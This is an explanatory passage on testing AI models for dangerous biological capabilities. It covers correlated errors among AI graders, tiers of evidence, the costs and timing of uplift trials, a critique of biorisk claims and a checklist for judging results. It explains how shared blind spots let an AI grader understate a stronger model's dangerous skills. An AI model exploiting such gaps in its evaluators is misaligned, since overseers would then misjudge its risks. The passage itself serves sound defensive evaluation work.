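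Testers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, but the grader can have the same blind spot, since models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies.

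The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. For example, suppose that in a hypothetical test the grader answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and the other 40 questions wrong. Both models miss the same 20 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 12 of them. The grader marks those 12 answers as right, so the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60.

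A stronger model gets all 80 right and 10 more. The grader marks those 10 wrong but accepts 6 of the model's 10 real mistakes, so the model scores 86 instead of 90. A score that is too low is the more worrying error for safety, because a new model may have learned something about a dangerous task that an older grader hasn't. An answer key written by specialists reduces the problem, but the grader still has to recognise a right answer in unfamiliar words.

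Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to pick the better of two answers and measured how far the models' errors coincided. If *n* graders have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent graders:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten graders. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. On a second set of answers, which were about safety, these three were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the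 time.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, since good graders would all disagree with a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also shared errors with a cheaper, faster kind of grading model. It lists possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading of the marking instructions and disagreement among the human raters. None of the three studies tested graders on laboratory work or physical skill, so the size of the problem there is unknown. It could well be worse, because graders learned from the same limited written record of such work as the models they mark.

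Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend checking graders against answers with trusted labels, as do Hossain and colleagues. Kim, Garg and colleagues would do this separately for every combination of grader and model. These answers also have to include enough from the areas where a blind spot is likely. In the robot safety tests described earlier, GPT-5 agreed with human experts on about 93% of a sample. A grader with that record could still be wrong about every answer involving force or timing if those answers made up only 7% of the sample.

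### Two ladders of evidence

Since every kind of test has gaps, evaluators need to decide how much weight to give each. SecureBio ranks the evidence on biological risk in four tiers. Luca Righetti, one of the organisers of the Active Site trial, makes a related proposal in a February 2026 post for METR.

| Kind of evidence | SecureBio | Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and forecasts | First tier: enough to start research, too weak to persuade sceptics | Forecasts made before a trial help people interpret its result |
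| Written and computer-based tests | Second tier: cheap, repeatable and able to help rule a skill out | Run them on each new model, but don't rely on them alone now that models outscore experts |
| Trials with people in a laboratory | Third tier: the most convincing evidence short of an incident, but slow and expensive | Run them about every six months to check the cheaper tests |
| Incidents and near misses | Fourth tier: the strongest evidence, and too late | Not part of the proposal |

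SecureBio and Righetti differ most on cost. SecureBio says a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large trial costs millions. Righetti reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. By his figures, the cost of a trial is comparable to that of a large benchmark.

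The cost of repeating a test matters more than the cost of building it, though, and benchmarks are clearly cheaper to repeat. Testers can run an existing benchmark on next month's model for a fraction of the original price. But Righetti points out that models overtake the human scores on most benchmarks within months, and the benchmarks then lose much of their value for ruling out risk. He also says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place, and that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year.

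Timing is a harder problem. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the trial was running. The proposal is therefore to run trials every six months and use benchmarks to cover the time between them. Even on that schedule, a model released just after one trial began would wait almost six months for the next, and nearly eight months for a result if that trial also lasted eight weeks.

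Righetti accepts the delay only if the developer can still strengthen a model's safeguards after release and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. That excludes open-weight models, which nobody can recall. For these models, developers need the evidence before release and a larger margin for error.

SecureBio suggests a way to make each trial useful for longer. Researchers would find the points where a model's bad advice caused participants to fail, write a cheap test covering those points, and run it on every new model. SecureBio calls these tests "correlates of uplift", after the easily measured immune markers that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection. Rodriguez and colleagues have already done some of this work for the cloning task, but only a second trial could show whether participants succeed more often in the lab when they use models that score better on such a test.

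Trials can also give false reassurance. SecureBio warns that people may conclude "no risk" from a study that could not have detected it. Trials may also test the wrong people. SecureBio guesses that the first person to cause harm with AI's help is more likely to be someone who could almost have done it without AI than a complete novice.

### The objection that claims outrun the evidence

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) think concern about biological risk goes further than the scientific evidence supports. They reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. The one that reported a potential for uplift had only 9 to 12 participants and no comparison with ordinary internet access. Two larger studies, with 45 and 100 participants, made that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported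 "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but didn't give enough detail to judge whether it was significant.

The review also argues that getting information is only an early stage of an attack. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to succeed at every later step. Peppin and colleagues therefore call for "whole-chain risk analysis", which examines how a model affects each stage instead of testing its knowledge alone. The bicycle calculation supports this approach by showing that a large gain on one step can make little difference to the whole.

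They call the risk a future one rather than an immediate threat, but they do not claim it is small, and they write that dismissing it would be irresponsible. The studies they reviewed were too limited to rule out a moderate effect, as the researchers who ran them acknowledged. The studies also tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. Newer evidence is mixed. Anthropic found notable uplift in a planning trial with Claude Opus 4, but the Active Site trial found no significant uplift in the laboratory.

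The main reply is that waiting for better evidence is risky. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Safeguards also take time to build. Righetti notes that recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that started building safeguards only after a trial had found a serious risk would have to delay release or leave a dangerous model in use until they were ready.

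Righetti separates when to start building safeguards from when they must work reliably, which resolves much of the disagreement. Benchmark scores and plausible arguments are enough to justify building and testing a safeguard, since being wrong would do only modest harm. They are a weaker basis for measures that block a lot of legitimate biology, and here the demand for whole-chain evidence is reasonable. Peppin and colleagues' objection is strong against the claim that a benchmark score proves an attack has become likely, but much weaker against preparing for the possibility.

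SecureBio develops biological tests, and several of the review's authors work for Cohere, which develops language models, so each side has some interest in the outcome. That is another reason to agree on what a result will mean before anyone sees it.

### A checklist for judging a result

1. Before testing, write down which decision the result will inform and what score would change it.
2. Decide whose use of the model matters, such as a beginner, a technician or a specialist, and match the elicitation to that person's skills, money and tools.
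3. List everything the task requires, and ask someone who does it which parts the test leaves out.
4. If the score is low, try other formats, more computing power and hints from someone who hasn't seen the answers.
5. Test the model together with any person, tool or robot that could fill its gaps.
6. If the score is high, estimate success at the steps the test didn't cover before drawing conclusions about the whole task.
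7. Have specialists mark a sample of the answers, with extra ones from the areas where the grader may share the model's blind spots.
8. Estimate how many real cases the test would catch, and report the probability that remains after a fail as a range.
9. Record the model version, settings and date, and test again when any part of the system changes.
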